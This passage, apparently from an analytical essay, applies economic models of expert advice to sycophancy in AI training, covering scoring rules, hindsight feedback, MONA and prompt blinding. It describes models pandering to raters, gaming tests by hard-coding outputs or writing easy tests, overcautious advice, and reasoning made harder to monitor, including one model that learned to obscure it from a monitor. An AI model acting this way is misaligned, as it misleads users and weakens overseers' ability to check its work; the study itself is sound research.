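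In a variation on the earlier example of career concerns, an adviser can withhold information even when the evaluator always learns the truth. As before, able advisers read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, weak ones 60% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. This time the evaluator thinks that A is true with probability 80%. If she takes reports at face value, her estimate of the chance that an adviser is able rises from 50% to 60% when he turns out to be right and falls to 20% when he turns out to be wrong.

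An adviser whose evidence points to B should still think A slightly more likely, at about 57%. He says A because he can then expect to end with a reputation of 43%, compared with 37% if he says B. An adviser whose evidence points to A also says A, but he should be 92% sure. The evaluator hears the same report from both and cannot tell whether the adviser should be 57% or 92% sure, which may determine whether to commission another test or go ahead.

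A is this adviser's best guess, so he isn't lying. The problem is that his reward depends only on whether he is right or wrong. A model that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same incentive. It scores best by always giving the most probable answer, and mentioning doubt doesn't raise its score.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule rewards stated probabilities in such a way that an adviser does best, on average, by stating what he actually believes. The quadratic rule is a common one. If the adviser says that A has probability x, he earns 1 − (1 − x)² if A is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If he really believes that the probability is r, his average reward is

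1 − r(1 − r) − (x − r)²

Only the last term depends on what he says, and it is zero when x equals r. The adviser who believes 57% expects about 0.755 if he says so and about 0.703 if he repeats the evaluator's 80%.

Some plausible rules lack this property. Suppose instead that he earned x if A were true and 1 − x if it were false. If he thought A even slightly more likely than not, he would do best to claim he was certain of it.

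An evaluator who rewards advisers with her good opinion cannot adopt the quadratic scoring rule, because she cannot choose what to think of them. A firm can write a scoring rule into a bonus contract, but promotions and reputations will still depend on impressions. An AI developer can commit to the rule when training a model, and the model has no separate reputation at stake. The developer can therefore avoid the problem of experts who want to look competent, at least on questions whose answers the developer eventually learns.

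Hörner and Onuchic show that even limited freedom over how to reward answers can matter. In their model, a human rater compares two chatbots and picks the one she thinks is informed. One has the answer, while the other has no information but tries to appear informed. The rater has a rough idea of the truth and can reject answers that contradict it. When both answers fit, she has no reason to prefer either. If she then chooses at random, the incentive to give safe, moderate answers returns, but if she favours the more extreme answer, the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth.

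The uninformed chatbot still makes things up, and in some versions of the model its inventions are biased towards what the rater finds plausible. The result also requires one chatbot to be better informed than the other and the rater to follow an exact tie-breaking rule. Real raters probably do not follow such a rule, though a developer could build one into the reward.

A scoring rule rewards honesty only on the answers that the developer scores. Suppose he applies the quadratic rule with probability q and otherwise gives the model g × x points, where x is the probability it assigns to the user's claim. The report that earns the most points on average is then the model's honest probability plus (1 − q)g ÷ 2q. With g = 0.3 and q = 50%, a model that gives the claim a 20% chance would report 35%. At q = 90%, it would report just under 22%. Checking more often shrinks the distortion but doesn't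 remove it as long as unchecked answers still earn approval.

Developers can apply scoring rules to a language model by asking it questions whose answers they already know and having it give a probability with each answer. This rewards calibration, which means that claims the model rates at 70% should prove true about 70% of the time. Developers can also ask for forecasts and score them once the outcome is known. To avoid waiting, they can use events that have already happened but are too recent to appear in the model's training text. Because forecasts are checked against actual events, the answers used for scoring are less likely to contain popular misconceptions.

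Neither method controls what the adviser says besides the number. The employee with the doomed deal could have put its chances at 5% and still spent the rest of the meeting giving reasons for hope. An honest probability does little good if the boss remembers the tone and forgets the number.

### Unequal costs and excess caution

Judging advice by whether it proved right can lead to worse decisions. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) examines a career-minded expert whose evaluator may or may not see the consequences of his decisions. If the evaluator sees them, the expert can become more likely to choose the action that probably matches the truth. This can leave the evaluator worse off when some mistakes do more harm than others.

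Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a bridge is unsafe. Closing a safe bridge causes a loss of 1, and leaving an unsafe one open causes a loss of 10. The expected loss is 2 if the bridge stays open and 0.8 if it closes, so the city should close it. But an engineer who wants to be right as often as possible will call it safe, and he will be right four times out of five. A developer can deal with this by making the reward reflect the loss from each kind of mistake, or by asking the model for a probability under a proper scoring rule and leaving the user to weigh the losses. The second approach suits a model with many users, since a false alarm may be trivial to one and ruinous to another.

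Judging advisers by outcomes can also make them too cautious when only some choices produce a visible result. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. If the organisation tries the risky option, everyone sees whether it worked. If it takes the safe option, nobody learns how the risky one would have turned out, and the expert's reputation doesn't change.

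Let S be the reputation she gains from a visible success, L the reputation she loses from a visible failure, and b any bonus for success. She recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

L ÷ (S + b + L)

If a failure hurts an adviser three times as much as a success helps her, she will recommend a risk only if it has at least a 75% chance of success. A bonus for success worth twice the reputational gain lowers the cutoff to 50%. The probability that the organisation follows her advice does not affect the cutoff, because it scales her possible gains and losses equally. Stricter approval procedures therefore reduce the number of experiments without changing what she recommends.

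Lukyanov and Vlasova also find that experts with better reputations demand stronger evidence before recommending a risk, provided that the damage from a failure grows enough relative to the benefit of a success as reputation rises. These experts would then recommend risks less often than juniors, and the risks they recommended would succeed more often. The pattern can reverse if that condition fails.

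The formula has a direct counterpart when a model may decline to answer. Suppose a refusal scores 0, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores -3. The model should answer only when it is at least 75% confident. With no penalty for mistakes, it should always guess. A developer can choose these scores to produce the caution he wants, but an expert's employer cannot choose how much right or wrong advice changes the expert's reputation.

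However, commitment does not supply missing outcomes. If an assistant talks someone out of starting a business, nobody finds out whether the business would have succeeded. A developer who collected results from real users would mostly learn how advice to go ahead turned out, and a model trained on those results could become too discouraging. Like sycophancy, this discouragement comes from a reward that does not measure whether the advice was good, though the two can look like opposites.

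### Rewards that software can verify

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the purest form of outcome reward in AI training. The developer collects problems whose answers software can check, such as math questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The software rewards the model when its final answer matches or its program passes. On these problems q is 100%, and nobody's approval affects the reward because no rater sees the answer.

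This should remove the reward for agreement, but only where the training problems include a user's opinion. If a mathematical question comes without one, the model learns to solve it but gets no practice in contradicting users. That may help explain why OLMo 3, in the comparison described earlier, agreed with users more often after a stage of training with computer-checked answers, though that stage may have differed from earlier ones in other ways.

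A developer could make the training more relevant by adding users' mistakes to the problems. For instance, a prompt could include a difficult integral and the user's confident but wrong solution, and the model would earn the reward only for the correct value. Some prompts should contain correct suggestions, or the model could learn to contradict users automatically. The checker could also grade the steps of the model's reasoning, but Prat's work on hidden actions suggests that closer monitoring is not always better.

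### Hindsight feedback

Most advice can't be checked against a known correct answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose judging it by simulated results. They argue that a rater who scores a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict how the advice will turn out. The conversation influences that prediction, so a chatbot can earn a higher score by making the user too optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user acts on the advice and a second model generates the consequences before the evaluator rates the conversation.

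The method depends on keeping the simulated consequences separate from the chatbot's claims. The developer leaves the conversation out of the prompt for the model that simulates the world, so a chatbot that falsely describes a television as 8K cannot make the simulated television 8K. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot cannot create them by misleading the user. Liang and colleagues argue that it therefore has no incentive to mislead. Simulation also solves the problem of timing, because the developer has the consequences before computing the reward.

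Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot could see the price and features of three options. The user had to ask about the features, and in some versions of the task the price was hidden too. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each task, with feedback given either immediately after the conversation or after the simulated outcome.

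The user's benefit was scored from −1 to 1. Buying something that failed to meet the user's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In the shopping task, training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while the user's benefit fell below zero. Training on hindsight feedback raised both.

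The researchers then tested the shopping chatbots with 200 people recruited online. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned one of the two chatbots before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
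|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings in the top row are nearly identical. People could not tell at the time which chatbot was serving them badly, so more of these ratings would not have helped a developer find out. Once people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots more than a point apart.

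Several features of the experiment limit how far this result extends to sycophancy. Most of the harm came from false or rosy product claims that were meant to please the user but did not agree with anything the user had said. The outcome was also easy to simulate, because a table listed whether each product had the required feature. The simulated outcome of a friendship or lawsuit would depend much more on the simulator's assumptions, and a simulator that shared the user's misconception would reward the model for repeating it. The participants were not spending their own money. Those who did not buy learned nothing further, so their ratings could not have shown when the chatbot had discouraged a good purchase. The same one-sided evidence makes Lukyanov and Vlasova's experts cautious.

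Some evidence suggests that the effect carries over to other tasks. The researchers trained a Llama-3-8B model only on the shopping task, then tested it on TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. On its sycophancy measure, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate feedback raised the score to 0.700, and training on hindsight feedback lowered it to 0.667. These changes are in the predicted direction but small. Hindsight feedback had a larger effect on the average score for avoiding false statements, raising it from 0.44 to 0.50, while immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43.

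### Gaming the outcome measure

An outcome reward encourages whatever produces a good measurement, which may differ from a good result. According to economic research described by Maskin and Tirole, company managers who fear a takeover or dismissal choose investments that pay off quickly, even when slower ones would be worth more, or smooth out the income they report. Shareholders in these cases judge managers only by the results that arrive early.

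A model that writes programs can do something similar. If the tests try only ten inputs, a program that stores the ten expected outputs will pass without solving the problem. The formula for q counts such an answer as checked and right, so a high checking rate gives no protection against it. The developer can keep some tests hidden, vary the inputs, or have people inspect a sample of the programs that pass. Inspection relies on human judgement again, although spotting a list of stored outputs is easier than judging whether a complicated program is correct.

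Hindsight feedback prevents one kind of gaming by keeping the chatbot's claims out of the simulation, but the chatbot can still game the feedback by influencing which option the user chooses. If the simulation reveals only whether a television has 8K resolution, a chatbot can recommend an expensive set that meets the requirement and not mention a cheaper one that also does. The buyer will be satisfied both before and after learning the outcome. Liang and colleagues' utility measure would detect the overspending because it accounts for price, but outside an experiment a developer usually cannot see the user's true benefit.

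The amplification formula from the previous section gives the most weight to the highest-scoring answers, so if even a few answers exploit a fault in a check, heavy training will make them common. A check that works well for auditing a finished model may therefore become unreliable once the developer trains on it.

### Questions with no checkable outcome

Some questions have no outcome that settles them. Nobody can run a marriage twice to compare two pieces of advice, and people can disagree about whether a poem is good or a sacrifice was worthwhile even when they know all the facts. Here q is close to zero, and under the g ÷ (1 + g) rule even a small reward for agreement will prevail.

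Sycophancy seems to be most common in these areas. In the Anthropic analysis described earlier, it appeared far more often in conversations about relationships and spirituality than in personal guidance overall. The theory predicts this pattern if developers mostly correct what they can check.

Parts of a personal question may still be checkable. Someone who asks whether to lend money to a brother is asking about loyalty and risk, but also about interest, tax and what happens if the brother defaults. A developer can reward accuracy on the last three points, but cannot reward the overall recommendation in the same way. A model could get all the facts right and still arrange them to support what the user already wants.

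A developer might also hope that honesty learned on checkable questions will carry over to questions that can't be checked. The small improvement on TrustLLM somewhat supports this, but OLMo 3's increase in agreement casts doubt on it. Neither test covered the kind of personal advice where the problem appears to be worst. Unless honesty transfers more reliably, a developer who cannot raise q on these questions has to reduce g, the reward for agreement itself.

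## Showing the evaluator results but not choices

An evaluator who learns how advice turned out usually also knows what the advice was. Prat shows that using both to reward the adviser can be a mistake. In his model, an expert sometimes makes better decisions if the evaluator sees the results but never the decisions.

Prat distinguishes a decision (the action) from its result (the consequence). A fund manager's action is the portfolio he picks, and the consequence is the return his investors earn. Hiding the action works only if the evaluator can't infer it from the consequence. With two possible assets, an investor could work out the portfolio from the return and the asset prices, but real funds combine hundreds of stocks, which makes this harder.

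### An expert who wants to look able

In Prat's main example, the state of the world is equally likely to be 1 or 0. An expert receives a signal of 1 or 0, then chooses 1 or 0, and succeeds if his choice matches the state. Half of experts are able and half are weak. An able expert's signal is always right in state 1 but no better than a guess in state 0, while a weak expert's signal is no better than a guess in either state. The expert doesn't know which kind he is, and he only wants the evaluator to think he is able.

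Able experts receive signal 1 three quarters of the time and weak experts half the time. An expert with signal 1 therefore has a 60% chance of being able, and one with signal 0 has a 33% chance. Signal 0 is evidence of lower ability even though it is the more reliable signal, right 67% of the time compared with 60% for signal 1.

Suppose the evaluator sees both the choice and the result and believes that experts follow their signals. The table gives her estimate of the chance that an expert is able.

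| Expert's choice | The state was 1 | The state was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Only a weak expert can miss state 1, so choosing 0 there ruins his reputation. In state 0 everyone is guessing, and neither choice tells her anything. An expert with signal 0 thinks that the state is 0 with probability 2/3, and he compares two expected reputations:

- Choosing 0 gives him (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3.
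- Choosing 1 gives him (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 5/9.

He chooses 1, although it will probably be wrong. Experts with signal 1 choose it too, so the evaluator's belief that experts follow their signals cannot be correct. In every stable outcome, the choice is independent of the signal. The success rate is then 1/2, and the evaluator learns nothing about anyone's ability.

Now suppose the evaluator sees only whether the expert succeeded. If experts follow their signals, able ones succeed 3/4 of the time and weak ones 1/2, for an overall rate of 5/8. A success raises her estimate of the expert's ability from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's paper gives 2/5 for a failure, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3, and the argument works with either figure.) The expert can no longer gain from a choice that merely looks clever. With signal 0, he expects a reputation of about 0.51 from choosing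 0 and 0.42 from choosing 1, so he follows his signal. An expert with signal 1 also follows his.

The evaluator in this example has no opinion about the state. The expert conforms to her idea of what an able expert would say. This is a broader kind of pandering than agreeing with her about the facts. In an earlier version of the paper, Prat imagines an investor who thinks skill matters more for picking high-tech shares than for picking large established companies. A manager whose research favours the established companies may then buy high-tech shares to look skilled.

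Prat links this to a 1992 finding by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues that American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds did. Pension funds' clients are professionals who discuss strategy with the managers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. One of Lakonishok and colleagues' hypotheses was that close monitoring might cause the lower returns, but the two kinds of fund may also differ in other ways.

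### When the evaluator should look

Seeing the choice is not always harmful. Let an able expert's advantage in a state be how much more likely he is than a weak one to recognise it. If the two states are equally likely and signal 1 is the better news about ability, experts follow their signals in full view when

advantage in state 0 ÷ advantage in state 1 ≥ chance of signal 1 in state 0 ÷ chance of signal 1 in state 1

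The probabilities on the right are averages over able and weak experts. If state 1 has some other probability p, the right side is multiplied by p ÷ (1 − p). A mirror-image condition applies when signal 0 is the better news.

In the example, the left side is 0 because able experts have no advantage in state 0, and the right side is 2/3. If able experts recognised state 0 three quarters of the time, both sides would equal 1/2, and experts would be only just willing to follow their signals. If they recognised it more often than that, the evaluator should look at the choice, since looking would not change the expert's behaviour and would tell her more about him. If they recognised it less often, she should commit not to look.

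That commitment is hard to keep because, once the expert has chosen, the evaluator always gains by finding out what he chose. She gains most when ability matters far more in one state than in the other, which is also when the expert would distort his choice if he expected her to look.

Prat also finds that information about choices and information about results are complements: more of one makes the other safer. An expert who fakes the impressive signal fails more often than one who has it, but failure deters him only if the evaluator may see it. Suppose she sees the result with probability r and, independently, the choice with probability c. With the example's numbers, experts follow their signals as long as c is no more than 2r ÷ (6 + r).

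| Chance of seeing the result | Highest safe chance of seeing the choice |
|---|---|
| 25% | 8% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 100% | 29% |

Prat therefore expects institutions to keep a choice private until its results begin to appear. He notes that even Sweden, which has one of the world's strongest freedom of information laws, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

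### Raters see choices and not results

In ordinary preference rating, the rater sees the answer but not its results, which is the opposite of this remedy. In Prat's model, when the evaluator sees choices but not results, experts cannot be relied on to follow their signals, whatever the other parameters are. This is because one signal almost always suggests higher ability than the other, and nothing deters an expert from acting as if they had received it.

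For an AI model, the impressive signal could be a precise diagnosis or a confident tone. People who understand a problem can usually be specific about it, so a rater has some reason to prefer specific answers. A model can then score better by giving a specific answer even when it has little basis for one.

A rater cannot judge an answer without seeing it, but a developer can have her judge its results instead. Tests of a program, for example, check what it does and ignore how professional the code looks. The hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, described in the previous section, does this only partly, because the rater learns the simulated outcome but still rates the conversation. By Prat's argument, a rater who saw only what the customer bought and whether it suited him would be harder to impress. But she would miss any harm that the purchase record left out, such as a rude or manipulative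 sales pitch.

### Grading answers or reasoning steps

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can reward only the final answer (outcome supervision) or individual steps in the reasoning (process supervision). If the final answer counts as the result and the steps as the expert's choices, Prat's model seems to favour outcome supervision.

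Early experiments in mathematics gave some support to process supervision. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers produced similar numbers of wrong answers on school-level problems, but that feedback on steps led to fewer faulty arguments behind correct answers. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models in both ways and used them to choose among many solutions to harder problems. The reward model trained on steps picked correct solutions more often.

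These results are compatible with Prat's because a grader can check whether each step in mathematics follows from the one before, however clever it looks. Each step therefore has its own result, and the developer also knows the final answer. Prat's complementarity result favours this combination.

The danger is greater when a grader can only judge whether a step sounds sensible. If a model is reasoning about whether someone should leave a job, for example, the grader may reward the considerations she would have raised herself, and nobody will learn whether the advice was good. Process supervision then gives the model more opportunities to pander. A developer who follows Prat would grade steps mainly in subjects where he can also check answers, even though he may most want to grade them where he can't.

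### Keeping reasoning from graders

Developers also have a safety reason not to grade reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a chain of thought may contain information that training rewards the model for keeping out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. It may also contain a pandering model's private signal. In the earlier cases where a model's final line contradicted its reasoning, grading the reasoning for agreeableness might have taught the model to argue for the user's view from the start, which would have removed the evidence of pandering.

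OpenAI has adopted this policy as a guideline. On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early recommendations for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. Other systems are still supposed to monitor the model's actions during training and alert staff to misaligned ones.

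In Prat's model, watching the expert's choices can harm the evaluator in two ways. It can lead to worse decisions, and it can make the evaluator unable to tell able experts from weak ones. OpenAI's concern corresponds to the second harm, because the company wants to preserve a model's reasoning as evidence about the model, whether or not grading that reasoning would improve the answers.

Developers have not always managed to keep reasoning and grading apart. During some of the training of recent OpenAI models, graders accidentally read the models' reasoning. OpenAI found no clear damage, and an outside reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar errors at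 Anthropic. One error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

Reasoning can also become less informative even when no grader reads it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models much harder to monitor. OpenAI is more pessimistic in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which tracks how well models perform without writing out their reasoning and how much they can control what they write there. Better initial training and some changes in architecture improve performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI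 calls these measures imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

Training can also reward reasoning without asking anyone to approve of it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The method needs no monitor or labels, so the model has no grader's opinion to follow. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to obscure it from a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

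This would do more to help a developer detect pandering than to prevent it. For example, a model that writes "the user wants to hear yes, so the answer is yes" is still pandering, even though its reasoning is very informative.

### Approving steps in advance

In Prat's model, the expert makes a single choice, and any harm it does shows up in the result that the evaluator sees. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, and some can be harmful even if the final result looks good. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the reward to the tests as well as the program, so the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to pass. Hiding the steps from the evaluator would make this harder to catch.

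*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to remove the incentive. Its name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The developer rewards each step separately, and what happens later in the task does not affect the reward:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step helps with the rest of the task, so the planning comes from her foresight instead of from trial and error. If she sees that the tests are too easy, she withholds approval, and the agent gains nothing when its program later passes them. The agent also has no reason to learn a strategy she cannot understand, because the strategy's success would earn no extra reward.

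But the overseer is again judging a choice before she has seen its result. Suppose an agent must choose between two designs. Design A is worth 10 if it works and nothing if it fails, and design B is always worth 6. A test would show whether A works but would lower the final payoff by 0.5. The overseer is 95% sure that A works, but the agent has found a fault and puts the chance at 20%. Assume that no step earns an immediate reward and that whoever sees the test result then picks the better design.

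| Next step | Overseer's estimate | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Choose B | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Test A first | 9.3 | 6.3 |

An agent rewarded for the true outcome would run the test. Under MONA, it gets the most reward by choosing A, which it has good reason to think is the worst option. This is pandering in the original sense, because the reward is based on the overseer's mistaken belief.

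The agent could try to explain the fault to the evaluator. If its message persuaded her, she would approve of better steps later, but MONA gives no credit for later approval. The message earns a reward only if she already considers it useful when she judges it. This rule discourages the agent from gradually correcting her, but it also removes any incentive to spend several steps flattering her into a false belief.

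The overseer can reduce the problem by valuing checks even when she feels sure. In the example, she would approve the test if it cost less than 0.3. If she were completely certain that A worked, she would see no value in testing it. A developer could also show overseers how earlier projects turned out, which would improve their estimates without rewarding the current agent for its own results.

According to *MONA*, the developer accepts some single-step reward hacking, which is easier to address, in exchange for less of the multi-step kind. That trade seems right when the overseer can spot a bad step by looking at it. It is less convincing for pandering, where the step looks good to the overseer because she is mistaken. MONA therefore suits long tasks where harmful strategies are the main danger and the overseer knows the subject well. Outcome rewards are safer against pandering when the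 result is easy to check and the agent has few ways to cause harm while pursuing it.

### Whether the theory applies to a model without a reputation

An AI model has no career to protect, so Prat's problem does not arise when software determines the whole reward by checking results. It can return when a person or reward model scores the answer, because the score estimates quality from how the answer looks. Suppose a reward model scored the two choices in Prat's example as an evaluator who sees only the choice would, giving 3/5 for choosing 1 and 1/3 for choosing 0. Under the formula from the first section, a model that has signal 0 and initially chooses 0 nine times out of ten would come to choose 1 about 62% of the time at β = 10 and 96% at β = 20, even if it had no wish to look clever.

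The pressure to pander may last longer in training than in an institution. If every expert chose 1, a sensible evaluator would stop treating it as a sign of ability. But a reward model gives the impressive answer the same score, however common it has become, until the developer retrains the model.

Unlike Prat's evaluator, a developer can commit to ignoring something he has seen. He can record everything a model does and write a reward function that uses only part of the record. For AI, the theory therefore recommends keeping some information out of the reward, though the developer can still see it.

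Even then, information can affect training indirectly. If a developer reads the reasoning of several trained models and discards the models whose reasoning mentions flattering the user, he selects for reasoning that doesn't mention it. Some of the remaining models may be more honest, but others may still flatter the user without mentioning it in their reasoning.

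## Hiding the evaluator's opinion

Another remedy for pandering hides the evaluator's opinion from the adviser, whereas keeping a model's reasoning from its grader restricts what the evaluator sees. In the example from the first section, Prendergast's worker had a signal of 10 and a hint that his manager's view was about 4, and the report that paid him best was 6. Without the hint, reporting his own signal of 10 pays him best, so he stops pandering even though his manager still pays him for matching her view.

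But he also loses the true information in the hint, which would have moved an honest worker to 8. Whether that loss matters depends on who makes the final estimate. The table uses the same assumptions as before, including that the manager knows how the worker arrived at his report.

| Worker's report | Error variance if someone uses the report alone | Error variance if the manager adds her own view |
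|---|---|---|
| 10 (no hint) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 (hint, honest) | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 6 (hint, pandering) | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The manager does best if she hides her view and combines it with the worker's report afterwards, because a hint only adds a noisier version of her own opinion to the report. But someone who acts on the report alone does best with an honest worker who heard the hint. Similarly, a user with a well-founded opinion can weigh it against a model's independent answer, but if he simply adopts the answer, he makes no use of his own evidence.

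### Opinions the adviser can infer

A manager who keeps quiet may still reveal her view through the questions she asks or the people she promotes, which gives the worker a vaguer hint. If the noise in the hint has variance v, an honest worker gives the hint a weight of 1 ÷ (2 + v), while the report that earns the most gives it 2 ÷ (2 + v). The bonus therefore doubles the hint's influence, however vague the hint is. At v = 4, a hint of 4 would move an honest worker's report from 10 to 9 and a panderer's from 10 to 8.

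An adviser may also try to find out the evaluator's opinion. Maskin and Tirole mostly assume that an official knows which action voters favour. If she doesn't know and badly wants to stay in office, they expect her to pay for polls. In their earlier units, acting on her own preference is worth 1 and keeping office is worth δ = 3. Suppose voters re-elect her only if she chooses the action they favour, and she thinks each action is equally likely to be the popular one. Without a poll, she follows her own preference and expects 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. With a poll, she always keeps office and gets her preferred action half the time, for an average of 3.5. The poll is therefore worth 1 to her, as much as acting on her preference, but it would be worth nothing to an official who never faces re-election.

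The elected official also has less reason to study the issue itself. Suppose voters never learn how her decision turned out, and the popular action is right with probability p. An unelected official who shares the public's aims would spend effort worth up to 1 − p to find out which action is right. An elected one would spend at most (1 − p)(1 − δ) if δ is below 1, and nothing if it is higher. At p = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.30 for the unelected official and 0.15 for the elected one. Maskin and Tirole admit that this may overstate the case against elections, because in their model the public's beliefs contain no information that would help an official choose.

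### Hiding the criteria

An evaluator can also keep her opinion visible but hide how she will score the work. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies the use of such vagueness against employees who game an incentive scheme.

Suppose a consultant has ten hours to divide between checking a project's costs and checking its risks, and his score on each is the square root of the hours he spends on it. If he knows that the client will grade only the costs, he ignores the risks. If she will pick one of the two at random after he finishes, he covers both, because five hours on each earns him about 2.2 for certain, while ten hours on one earns about 3.2 half the time, or 1.6 on average. This depends on diminishing returns. If every hour earned one point, he would expect five points however he divided his time.

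A developer could do the same by switching between several sets of grading instructions. However, a model can adapt to the criteria without being shown them. Over many examples, training pushes it towards whatever scores well on average across all the instructions. If they all favour agreement, training will still push the model to agree, even if it has no information about which set applies.

### Removing the opinion from the prompt

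The most direct form of blinding in AI is to edit the user's message into a neutral question before the model reads it. The developer can then compare the model's answer with the one it gives to the original message.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested this. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and rewrote each one as a set of assertions, such as "I believe that couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version, and two of those models graded the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Answers to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to the assertions showed more, especially when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, since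 a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with.

The researchers then tried several ways to reduce sycophancy in answers to assertions. The figures below are effects on a log-odds scale, where lower values mean less sycophancy.

| What happened to the user's assertion | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| The model answered it directly | 1.13 |
| The model had an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
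| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| Another model turned it into a question and passed on only the question | −0.55 |

Only the last method hid the opinion, and it worked best. But the answering model achieved more than half the reduction when it did the rewriting itself, with the assertion still in view. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from answering a question instead of responding to a claim. Replacing "I believe" with "the user believes" helped only a little.

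The questions had no clear right answers, so the experiment could not show whether rewriting makes models more accurate. Sycophancy was also low from the start, with a median score of 1. Real conversations are harder to edit, because a user may have given his opinion several messages earlier. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models were more sycophantic when the user expressed an opinion over several rounds than when he stated it once. A rewriter that edits only the latest message would leave the earlier statements of opinion in place.

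The harm from hiding an opinion depends on what else the rewriter removes. Suppose someone writes, "I'm sure this rash is an allergy, because it started when I changed detergents." A careless rewrite to "What causes rashes?" would remove the evidence about the detergent along with the opinion that the rash is an allergy. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a user means, particularly in medical and mental health conversations, and suggest exempting situations where people want reassurance. Rewriting is also useless when the user is asking about the opinion itself, such as whether his argument is sound.

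Even the bare diagnosis has some value if the user is well informed, but current models may not use it well. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), the experiment by Wang and colleagues mentioned in the first section, users described their expertise in terms ranging from "rookie" to experienced practitioner, and this made almost no difference to how often models followed them. A model that follows beginners about as often as experts already fails to use much of the information that blinding would remove.

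### Hiding the opinion from the rater

A developer can instead show the model the whole message and hide the user's opinion from the rater. The rater sees a neutral version of the question and compares two answers without knowing which one agrees with the user. Agreeing with the user then earns a reward only when the rater happens to share the user's view.

Answers can reveal the user's opinion to the rater, for example by beginning with "You're right", so the developer would have to edit them too. Even hiding the opinion completely is not enough if raters and users tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement with the user would then predict the raters' choices, and the reward model would learn to reward it.

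Blinding also makes it harder for raters to recognise a good correction. An answer that explains where the user's reasoning went wrong may look like a digression to a rater who never saw that reasoning. Yet in Anthropic's tests, described earlier, corrections that explained the mistake competed with flattery much better than those that didn't. A blinded rater would also miss legitimate preferences, such as the client's wish for a blue door.

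Some indirect evidence suggests that people rate replies differently when the replies are addressed to them. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on replies to their own messages, whereas the crowd-workers for hh-rlhf chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the net preference for agreeable answers was higher for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8 percentage points), but lower in hh-rlhf (2.9 versus 12.5). People may defend their own opinions harder when more depends on them, while outsiders may become more careful. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and both groups could see the user's opinion, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of hiding it.

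### Training on paired prompts

A developer who doesn't want to edit users' messages after release can train the model to disregard the opinions in them. The developer writes two versions of each prompt that differ only in whether the user states a view, and trains the model to respond to both the same way.

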